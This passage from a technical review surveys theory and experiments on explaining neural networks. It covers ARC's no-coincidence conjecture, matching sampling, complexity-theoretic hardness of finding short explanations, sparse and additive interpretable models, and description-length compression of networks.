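ARC has proved the principle in a simpler setting. Take three groups of 10,000 points and join each pair from different groups with probability 1%. The expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000, so ten million triangles would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. According to Hilton, for large enough graphs with a surplus of roughly this kind, there is always advice that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of edges. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, a relative of the determinant. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a good test and moved on to circuits.

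The conjecture about reversible circuits may be impossible to prove. ARC expects that, if true, it doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit has property P by pure luck. Refuting it would also be very hard, since a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. ARC says in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

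*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), the main technical follow-up, presents a method for raising the 99%. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. That advice and an input that shows P fails prove that the circuit is a false positive, so recognising false positives is in NP. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so there is a polynomial-time translation f such that f(C) lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

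The stricter verifier requires acceptable advice for both C and f(C). If C has property P, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) also has P and C still passes. A false positive passes only if the old verifier is also wrong about f(C).

This helps only if the old verifier catches some of the translated circuits. The post assumes that f can be chosen so that each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining false positives. If that share is 10%, 44 rounds reduce them from 1% of random circuits to 0.01%. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 44 rounds raise it to the power 2^44, or about 18 trillion, which is polynomial only in a technical sense. Hilton does not see why the assumption should hold. He also finds the amplified conjecture plausible with such a large polynomial, so the result gives him little reason to doubt the original.

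### Networks in place of circuits

The 1 in 10^445 figure depends on a random circuit's outputs being nearly independent for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks with random weights have this property. In very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs approach independence as depth increases if and only if the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The result relies on an approximation that ignores the smaller effects of finite width.

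The common activation function ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, fails the condition because its average output is about 0.4. For two uncorrelated inputs, the correlation between the network's values is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds almost identically to nearly all inputs. Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU's output reverses this, so that a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually to zero. The function tanh meets the condition without adjustment.

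Dunbar and Aaronson state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As printed, this property does not seem rare enough. Each of the 2^n such inputs makes all the outputs negative with probability 2^(−n), so the expected number of inputs that do so is one. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, and no verifier can accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. Considering only half of the outputs would probably fix this. With n = 20 and ten outputs, the expected number of inputs that make all ten negative is 1,024.

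Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They note that reversible circuits remain the better baseline in one respect, because the dependence between outputs is exponentially small for those circuits but only polynomially small in their result for networks.

These networks are untrained, and ARC does not appear to have published a version of the conjecture for trained transformers. Applying the conjecture directly to trained transformers would have the same problem as ARC's first version, because if the surprising property is that the model predicts its training data well, a verifier can test this on a few thousand examples and accept without any advice.

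### Matching sampling

ARC's matching sampling principle does cover trained transformers, because it applies to every architecture and every setting of the parameters. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context c and an input x, both random, and suppose we want its average output over x for a given c. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ. Given θ, π, c and ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

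- it takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of M;
- its squared error, averaged over c, is no larger than that of sampling;
- it is mechanistic.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but ARC uses it to mean that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on a hundred n-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because it counts only the hundred inputs it has checked unless something in the structure connects them to the rest. The context c prevents π from simply containing the average. If c has 100 bits, there can be 2^100 different averages, which are too many to fit in π.

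Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. It may arise because different gates share inputs. In "(a and b) and (b and c)", treating the two halves as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true value is 1/8 because b appears in both. An explanation can identify these shared inputs. Alternatively, only the first ten bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case, π can specify which bits matter, and G can try all 1,024 settings.

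In the second case, part of the behaviour has no explanation shorter than brute force. The principle allows for this by giving G as much computation as sampling would use. If G has only enough computation for 512 runs, it does only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC aims to match sampling in general and hopes to beat it on networks with a lot of structure.

Like the no-coincidence conjecture, the principle implies that π exists but gives no way to find it. Most of the evidence so far comes from cases that need no π. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports, from both theory and experiments, that a method that draws no samples is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. ARC's approach to such networks tracks statistics such as means and covariances from layer to layer, and includes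 higher-order ones as the compute budget grows. For a network of width 256 and a budget of 100,000 runs, it would track statistics roughly up to covariances. The paper's results are good evidence that deduction can compete with sampling, but random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to describe.

ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Here π consists of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and ARC believes it can learn them while the network trains. As of November 2025, it had no efficient general way to turn the coefficients into an estimate.

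### Behaviour that has no reason

Sceptics can argue that some circuits have property P without any real explanation. If NP and coNP differ, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability, and the circuits built from them have no short proof of property P. Hilton answers that a reason need not be a proof. V could accept such a circuit because the circuit always flips its last block as a whole or not at all, which a random circuit practically never does. This saves the conjecture, but V would accept the same advice for a circuit built from a satisfiable formula, so someone who needs to know whether the circuit has property P learns very little from it. ARC acknowledges that the conjecture could be true with advice that has no natural reading as an explanation.

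Another objection is that with enough circuits to choose from, some will have property P by luck. This is true at n = 10. Specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes more than 20,000 bits, while a coincidence of 1 in 10^445 corresponds to only about 1,480 bits, so a vast number of circuits should have the property by chance. Hilton replies that a coincidence is outrageous only if it is too rare to be produced by choosing among that many circuits. The length of a circuit grows polynomially with n, but the improbability of property P, measured in bits, doubles each time n increases by one. By n = 17, a circuit takes at most 139,000 bits to specify, while the coincidence corresponds to 189,000. The conjecture depends on what happens for large n, where no circuit should have the property by luck.

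Training can also select for luck. Suppose a training algorithm tries a million random functions with yes-or-no outputs and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 50/50. That average will be about five standard deviations out, and nothing in the function's structure explains it. Under the matching sampling principle, π may state that the function was selected this way, and G must accept the claim without checking it. ARC considered requiring G to check such claims, but this would multiply G's running time by the length of θ. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about a billion times as much computation, so ARC prefers the version in which the explanation goes unchecked.

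## Which models are hard to explain, and whether training produces them

The NP-hardness proofs for circuits use networks designed to be hard to explain, such as the one built from a graph. Gradient descent may never produce a network like that. The difficulty also depends on what the person explaining a model can do with it, which alone can determine whether the same short rule is trivial or practically impossible to find.

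### The same 60 bits, found in four ways

Suppose a model has 60 inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes a parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs in a secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. We can describe it with 60 bits, one for whether each input is in the subset. There are 2^60 possible subsets, or about 1.15 × 10^18.

Someone who can run the model on any input needs 61 runs to find the subset. Setting only the first input to 1 gives an output of 1 exactly when that input is in the subset, and the same test works for the other 59 inputs. One more run, with every input at 0, shows whether the model reverses all its answers.

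If the searcher can't choose the inputs and sees only random examples with correct outputs, each example still gives an equation about the subset. For instance, if the first two inputs are 1, the rest are 0 and the output is 1, then exactly one of the first two inputs is in the subset. Seventy random examples almost always determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in roughly 60³ = 216,000 operations.

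If a tenth of the outputs are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, because it combines equations and a few errors spoil the whole solution. With 60 inputs, the searcher can instead draw 60 examples, solve them as if all were correct, test the solution on fresh examples, and start again if it fails. This should work after about 1,900 attempts. With 600 inputs, it would take about 10^28 attempts. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities, and some cryptographic schemes rely on there being none.

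Other methods use only averages over many examples, such as how often the output agrees with a guess. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is right about 59 of the 60 inputs looks no better than a random one. Comparing the output with functions other than parities hardly helps. For any such function, the squares of its correlations with all 2^60 parities add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with it. If averages are accurate to 0.001, a comparison that shows no correlation rules out at most a million subsets. Ruling out all 2^60 subsets therefore takes about 10^12 comparisons, and this number doubles with each additional input.

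An interpreter who has the weights can run the model on any input, so 61 runs are enough to find the subset. A similar method works even if the model differs from the parity on 10% of inputs. The interpreter can take 50 random inputs, flip each of their 60 bits in turn, and record how often each flip changes the output. Flipping a bit in the subset changes the output at least 80% of the time, and flipping any other bit changes it at most 20% of the time. This takes 3,050 runs and almost certainly classifies all 60 bits correctly. Noisy parities are hard to learn from random examples, but an interpreter with the finished model avoids that difficulty by choosing the inputs.

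The 61 runs are enough only because we knew the rule was a parity. An interpreter who doesn't know what kind of rule to look for has to search a much larger set of descriptions, and having the weights doesn't determine which language those descriptions should be written in.

### What average-case theory covers

If any program can be a description, the central average-case result is Liu and Pass's theorem that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a time limit, but someone explaining a model needs the program itself. The equivalence also holds for finding a shortest program, so on random strings, computing the length and finding the program are either both hard or both easy.

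A random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself, so the string's own length is nearly always a close estimate of the length of its shortest description. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this estimate.

The hard cases are strings that look random but have a shorter description, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. An algorithm allowed to make rare mistakes could get all of these strings wrong. If the generator stretches 100 bits to 1,000, its outputs are at most one in 2^900 of all 1,000-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little randomness, which makes its outputs common enough for mistakes on them to count.

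Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, starts from labelled examples instead of random strings, which is closer to explaining a model. The problem is to decide whether some program of at most s bits gives the right label for every example within a time limit. Ker-I Ko raised this problem in 1991 and showed that the usual kind of proof could not establish that it is NP-hard. Hirahara used a different kind of proof to show that it is NP-hard under randomised reductions. The problem stays hard even if it is guaranteed that either an efficient program of s bits gets every label right, or no program does noticeably better than a coin flip, even if it is much longer than s bits and has unlimited time.

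In the favourable case, the short program computes a parity, meaning it reports whether a certain subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones. Gaussian elimination easily finds a parity that fits the examples, but it is hard to decide whether any such parity has a short program. If the first two inputs are equal in every example, adding both to the subset doesn't change the result on any of them, and with many such dependencies, very many subsets fit. One of them may be "every seventh input", while the rest have no pattern. More data would not help, because the searcher already has a circuit that generates the examples.

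Hirahara proves that computing the time-bounded description length of a string is NP-hard when some positions may take any value. For complete strings, the question is still open. Finding a short explanation of a model's behaviour only on realistic inputs is a similar problem, because the explanation may give any output on the other inputs. Ignoring those inputs can only shorten the best explanation, but it also leaves more candidates to search through.

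These are worst-case results. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, study an average-case version in which the program only has to fit most of the examples. The task is to estimate the length of the shortest such program up to some factor. The factor depends on a number ℓ, roughly the number of bits of help that a sampler needs to produce the examples from random coin flips. For random inputs labelled by a random function, ℓ is 1, although the function itself may take 2^n bits to describe. For large ℓ, they prove two equivalences:

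- estimating the length to within a factor slightly below ℓ is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average;
- estimating it to within a certain constant times ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

"Hard on average" here means hard for at least one distribution of problems that an efficient program can generate. Training is one such program, since it draws a random seed and produces a network that can label random inputs. So if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could roughly estimate, for most trained networks, the length of the shortest program that reproduces most of the network's behaviour. If one-way functions do exist, some distribution of problems is hard, but the theorem gives no reason to think training generates it.

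Under cryptographic assumptions, there are also networks with a short description that nobody can feasibly recover, even from the complete weights.

### Whether gradient descent could reach them

Gradient descent adjusts each weight by an average over a batch of examples, so ordinary training on large batches has much the same limitation as the methods that use only averages. Starting from random weights, it gets almost no signal about a parity of all 60 inputs, so training would fail and leave no working network to explain.

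Some networks are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) prove that even shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn from normally distributed inputs, assuming that a certain simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists. Training is itself an efficient search, so it can't produce a function that no efficient search could find from the data.

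A parity of a few inputs is easy to explain. If it uses three inputs out of 60, an interpreter can test all 34,220 possible choices. Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in 2022 that standard networks do learn such small parities, though the number of training steps grows steeply with the number of inputs in the parity.

But training may find a function without finding its shortest description. Suppose a bank approves applicants who meet the conditions "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)". The rule is equivalent to eight clauses that must all hold, such as "a or c or e" and "a or c or f". A learner can start with every clause of up to three conditions and delete each one that an approved applicant violates. This takes polynomial time and gives an accurate model. But if each of the three ways to qualify has 20 conditions, the rule has 60 conditions and the equivalent list has 8,000 clauses.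 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that finding a rule with three ways to qualify that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard.

If the model follows the three-way rule on all inputs, someone who can also run it on inputs of their choice can recover an accurate rule in polynomial time. Even with this access, finding the rule remains hard if the model follows it only on the kind of applicants in its training data.

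In theory, gradient descent can also learn some hard functions. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that, from a specially designed starting point, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. This includes the parity of all 60 inputs, which Gaussian elimination can learn. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so the proof doesn't show what usually happens. No theorem yet settles whether typical trained networks are hard to explain. Experiments with models that people chose or trained to be easier to explain are more informative.

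### Readable models

A model that people can read can still be hard to explain. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, analyse decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and groups of such models that vote. Suppose a bank approves anyone who matches at least one of its rules. Each rule may be easy to read, but finding out whether the bank ever rejects anybody means searching for an applicant who matches none, which is the satisfiability problem again. Many of the paper's hardness proofs use this connection. Some explanations are harder to find for sets of rules than for decision trees.

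How hard a model is to explain also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". Finding a set of pixels that fixes the answer, and from which no single pixel can be dropped, takes polynomial time. But if a pixel is dropped, the answer may change only for images that look like no digit at all. Excluding those images requires a second model, probably a neural network, to recognise realistic ones. The search then has to check whether any image the network accepts would change the answer, which makes the task NP-hard. Excluding unrealistic images may allow a smaller set of pixels, since fewer images can change the answer, but finding that set takes much more computation.

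### Additive models

A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

The model answers "yes" if the sum is at least 0. The inputs don't interact, so an interpreter can work out separately how far each one could lower the sum.

As with the bank's perceptron, fixing the inputs with the largest possible drops gives a smallest sufficient reason, but finding the drop for each small network now takes a verifier. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) bound each drop just closely enough to rank the inputs, since a drop between 3.9 and 4.2 must be larger than one between 1.8 and 2.1. Binary search over the ranked inputs then finds how many to fix, so the number of checks on the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For general networks, the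 number of checks can be exponential.

They compared the method with a greedy search that drops inputs one at a time, starting with those the model is least sensitive to. This search guarantees only that no remaining input can be dropped.

| Dataset | Inputs, new method | Inputs, greedy search | Time, new method | Time, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.27 | 36 s | 637 s |
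| CREDIT | 3.76 | 3.82 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 9.45 | 318 s | 250 s |

The new method was much faster on two datasets but slower on the third, where a greedy search in arbitrary order took only 146 seconds (and kept 15.6 inputs). Additive structure reduces the computation needed to find the smallest reason, whereas a greedy search often stops at a longer one. The structure doesn't by itself make the smallest reason smaller.

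Checking takes most of the remaining time. When the researchers replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search took 5 to 7 seconds and returned even smaller sets, of about three inputs. But only 31% of those explanations on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the small networks.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) gives more mixed results on the complexity of several kinds of explanation. If every input can take only a few listed values, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time whatever the components are, because an algorithm can try all the values of each input. With continuous inputs, the problem still takes polynomial time if the components are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), but it is coNP-hard if they are neural networks. The hardness result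 is consistent with the faster algorithm, which reduces the number of verifier calls but not the worst-case time of each call.

The pattern is partly reversed for the question of whether an input can ever affect the answer. If inputs take a few listed values, this question is coNP-complete, since an input with a small effect can change the result only when the others add up to almost exactly the threshold. With splines and continuous inputs, the sum of the others takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so those two values are enough to answer the question in polynomial time.

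Additivity prevents the model from representing interactions between inputs. It can't even learn the parity of two inputs, because the effect of each input on the answer depends on the other.

### Networks that output their own explanations

Additive models simplify the search by restricting what a model can compute. Another approach keeps an ordinary network and trains it to output a sufficient reason with every prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, add a second output that gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and selects those that score at least 0.5. The network then runs again with the selected inputs unchanged and the others altered. Training minimises

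L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card,

where the three terms penalise wrong predictions, changes in the answer on the second run, and high scores, which lead to large selections.

The researchers also prove that these reasons are hard to find after training. When the other inputs all take fixed replacement values, a candidate can be checked with a single run, but approximating the size of the smallest reason to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is still NP-hard for every ε > 0, where n is the number of inputs. The same is true with random replacement values. The training method doesn't contradict these hardness results, because it can change the network until a small selection works and doesn't guarantee that the selection is the smallest.

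On MNIST digits, the selections averaged 1.42% of the image, about 11 pixels. The best competing method, applied to a normally trained network, needed 2.35% and took 4.3 seconds per image, while the network trained to make its own selections took about a millionth of a second. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the selections averaged 0.46% of the image and took about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other methods took two minutes or more. But only 81% of the selections held up when an attack altered the remaining pixels, and the network's accuracy fell by 4.7%. On two language tasks, the selections were longer than those of the other methods, up to 54% of the text, but usually much more reliable. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

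This design needs almost no search after training, and on some tasks it also shortens the explanation. However, in the tests above, the attack could change each pixel outside the explanation by at most 0.12, so most of the digit was still visible. Eleven pixels may be sufficient mainly because the network tolerates small changes. In a harsher test on MNIST, random values replaced the other pixels, and a network trained for this needed only 0.65% of the image, about five pixels. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit, so the network may have learned to encode its answer in its choice of pixels. Nothing in the loss prevents this.

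A sufficient reason also identifies only the inputs that fix an answer. It doesn't explain the computation that leads from them to the answer.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the computation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. They trained a mask to select which units to keep, and held the others at their average values.

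These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit on the examples that led to it.

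Individual circuits in weight-sparse models are shorter than in ordinary models, but the description of the whole model may not be. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, in addition to the bits for its value. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes local explanations easier to find, but a list of separate explanations for millions of weights is still very long.

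Sparsity doesn't remove the worst-case hardness of finding circuits. The network built from a graph is sparse because each edge unit takes input from only two vertex units. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 100,000 edges, only about one in 330 of the possible weights is nonzero. Yet a fast general method for finding the smallest circuits in such networks would also find cliques. If circuits in these transformers are easier to find, the reason is what training produced rather than sparsity alone.

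Some evidence suggests that the search did become easier. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might be able to trace it without examples of the task. For bracket counting, the corresponding components have 283 connections, and about 1,200 more lead to parts that the simplified account leaves out. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without task data. They chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They also had to remove some unnecessary units that the automatic pruning had left in.

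For these simple tasks, sparse training shortens the explanation and probably makes it easier to find, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

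Because of these drawbacks, Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark, and translating that change back, made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, even a better search would not find a short explanation, because none would exist.

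## Whether a compressible model is one whose short description can be found

When a search finds no short explanation of a model, either none exists or the search missed it. Usually nobody can tell which, because nobody knows how long the shortest explanation is. One way to avoid this problem is to plant a short solution before the search starts.

### A network with a known short description

Shaw and colleagues did this with transformers. Their training objective counts the bits needed for the weights plus the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. They describe each weight by a bell curve instead of a single number. A weight with a wide curve needn't be exact, so it takes few bits. Groups of weights share a prior, a mixture of several bell curves that training adjusts along with the weights. The number of bits for a weight is the KL divergence between its curve and the prior,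 so weights that cluster around the prior's peaks take fewer bits. This number changes smoothly, so gradient descent can minimise it.

In principle, using this objective loses very little. A large enough transformer can simulate any program within given limits on time and memory, and Shaw and colleagues prove that their code can describe the necessary weights in about as many bits as the program itself. The proof shows that this short description exists, but an optimiser may never find it.

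The test task was to compute the parity of a string of 0s and 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and the test set had strings of 21 to 40. The researchers wrote a program that moves along the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit whenever it reads a 1. A compiler called ALTA turned this program into weights for a 42-layer transformer, which the researchers compared with networks trained from random starting weights.

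| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled weights score about 3,000 times lower than 2.8 million bits on the same objective. This shows that parity has a short solution in this architecture and that the objective favours it, but the optimiser failed to find it or anything close to it. Without the compiled weights, the 2.8 million bits could also have meant that the objective favours long solutions or that parity has no short one.

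It also missed a trivial solution. Sending 100,000 yes-or-no labels one by one takes about 100,000 bits. A network with all its weights at zero gives every label a probability of one half, so it encodes the labels in the same number of bits and needs almost none for its weights. The trained network's description is 28 times longer. Replacing Adam, the optimiser in the main experiment, with plain stochastic gradient descent didn't help, because the weights still took 2.4 million bits and the network no longer fitted the training data.

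The 870-bit description covers the randomly initialised network's answers only on the training strings, where both networks are always right. It doesn't describe everything that network does, because the two networks compute different functions on strings of more than 20 symbols.

A smaller experiment by Shaw and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a network with one hidden layer to copy four binary inputs to four outputs. There are only 16 possible inputs, so all networks with 100% accuracy behave identically. A hand-built solution had a total description length of 99 bits. The lowest total that training reached from random starting weights, with full accuracy, was 337 bits. When description length counted fully in the training objective, training shortened the description of the weights to 3 bits, but the network got only 54% of the outputs right.

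The learned prior suggests a reason. The hand-built network uses only three values, 20, 0 and −10, for its 148 weights and biases. With a prior that has a narrow peak at each value, encoding a weight can take less than one bit on average. In training, the prior's peaks merged into a single broad hump, and specifying a precise value within it takes more bits. Shaw and colleagues consider this one possible cause. They did not try every way of choosing the starting weights, so a better optimiser might still succeed.

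### Starting from the answer

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, obtained much shorter networks, but they did not have to find them from scratch. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage overfitting. The usual penalties, L₁ and L₂, grow with the size of the weights. Abudy and colleagues instead penalised the number of bits needed to write the network down, with each weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits in this code, while the smaller weight 1117/50,000 takes many because it carries more information.

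They tested the penalty on small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next one. The strings came from six artificial languages. In one, each string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. For each language they had a "golden" network that predicts perfectly. Description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores.

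In the main experiment, the starting population contained the golden network among random ones. In another, it contained only copies of the golden network, and the algorithm could change only the weights. Under the description-length penalty, the search kept the golden networks or made them shorter. Under the other penalties, it drifted to longer networks, most of which predicted worse. This is good evidence that the right networks score better under the description-length objective, but it doesn't show that a search would find them without starting from them. Evolutionary searches had produced some of the golden networks for the simplest languages, but Abudy and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to learn strings with two kinds of nested brackets failed because of the limits of the search.

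The experiments also show that a known solution can be much longer than the shortest one. For nested addition formulas, the golden network took 967 bits. Changing only its weights reduced this to 635 bits, and changing its structure as well reduced it to 431, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each of these figures, like the 870 bits for parity, is only an upper bound on the shortest length for its task, and nobody knows how far below 431 bits the minimum for the addition formulas lies.

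### Why failure to compress proves little

A network that one method can't compress may still have a short description. Proving that it has none is usually impossible if there is no limit on how long a description can take to run. Suppose someone could prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that a particular string has no description shorter than a million bits. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first that proves this about any string, and print that string. The program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits in total. It would therefore be a short description of a string that was proved to have none, so if the axioms are sound, no such proof exists.

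By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, a formal system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest description is longer than some fixed limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, far below the information in a large trained model. A string drawn at random almost certainly has no short description, although nobody can prove this for a particular string. A trained network is not drawn at random, so this probability argument does not apply to it.

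With a limit on running time, it is possible in principle to prove that no short description exists, but ruling out all descriptions of up to 100 bits by brute force means running about 2.5 × 10^30 programs.

### Short codes that nobody can read

Some methods produce very short codes for networks with hardly any search, but the codes explain nothing. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied one of these, prequential coding, to deep networks. Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images that both of them have. They agree beforehand on an untrained network, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels without any compression. Both then train the network on these labels and get identical results. Alice uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next labels, Bob decodes them, both train again, and so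 on. The total length is

Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ),

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gives the correct label yᵢ after training on earlier labels only.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each, the next 100 take half a bit each, and by then the network is good enough that the remaining 800 take 0.1 bits each. The total is 100 + 50 + 80 = 230 bits.

Using prequential coding, Blier and Ollivier encoded the 60,000 labels of the MNIST digits in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for sending the labels directly. Sending a network's weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take more than 8.6 million bits. Blier and Ollivier also tried a variational code, which, like the objective of Shaw and colleagues, describes the weights by probability distributions and minimises the total length directly. It took 22,200 bits, more than five times as many as prequential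 coding, which uses standard training. They could not explain the gap but list imperfect optimisation among the possible causes.

Part of a prequential code pays for the labels themselves and part for what the network learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by subtracting what the labels would cost with the finished network:

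EDL = prequential length − n × test loss,

where n is the number of labels and the test loss is the average number of bits per label on new data. If the finished network in the example needs 0.1 bits per label, the excess description length is 230 − 100 = 130 bits. It is easy to compute because it needs only the training log and a test set. Donoway and colleagues want to use it to tell whether fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. They specify that it measures predictive compression and not semantic information. Bob also gets the starting model for free, so for a fine-tuned language model the count leaves out everything it learned earlier.

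*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prequential code encodes only labels, not weights, so those 130 bits are not the length of a description of the network. The paper studies a similar quantity, which subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with the finished network instead of subtracting the test loss. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, it proves that the expected value of this quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. But the bound holds for a particular code, which gives short descriptions to the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce.

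To use a prequential code, Bob has to repeat the training, and he ends up with the same unexplained weights as Alice. The 4,100 bits contain no list of features and no circuit. So a method that anyone can run can compress a network a great deal without bringing anyone closer to explaining it.

### Why Kolmogorov complexity doesn't register the search

Kolmogorov complexity has a related defect as a measure of how hard an explanation is to find. Suppose a program can check whether a string π is a correct explanation of a model M. Then consider the program "go through all strings from the shortest upwards, run the checker on each, and print the first one that passes". Given M, this program prints an explanation whenever there is one. Its length is the length of the checker plus a constant, so

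K(π | M) ≤ c,

where c is the same for every model. If the checker takes 400 bits and the loop around it takes 100, then K(π | M) is at most 500 bits, even if π has a million bits and nobody could find it before the Sun burns out. (Picking out a later string that also passes takes a few more bits, to give its place in the list.) This generalises what happened with the divisor network, where "try every divisor" was a short description of the prime factors.

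A measure of how hard a short description is to find has to take running time into account. A fixed time limit, as in K^t, does this crudely, because a program that finishes just within the limit gets the same score as one of equal length that finishes at once.

### Levin's Kt and universal search

In symbols, Levin's measure is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

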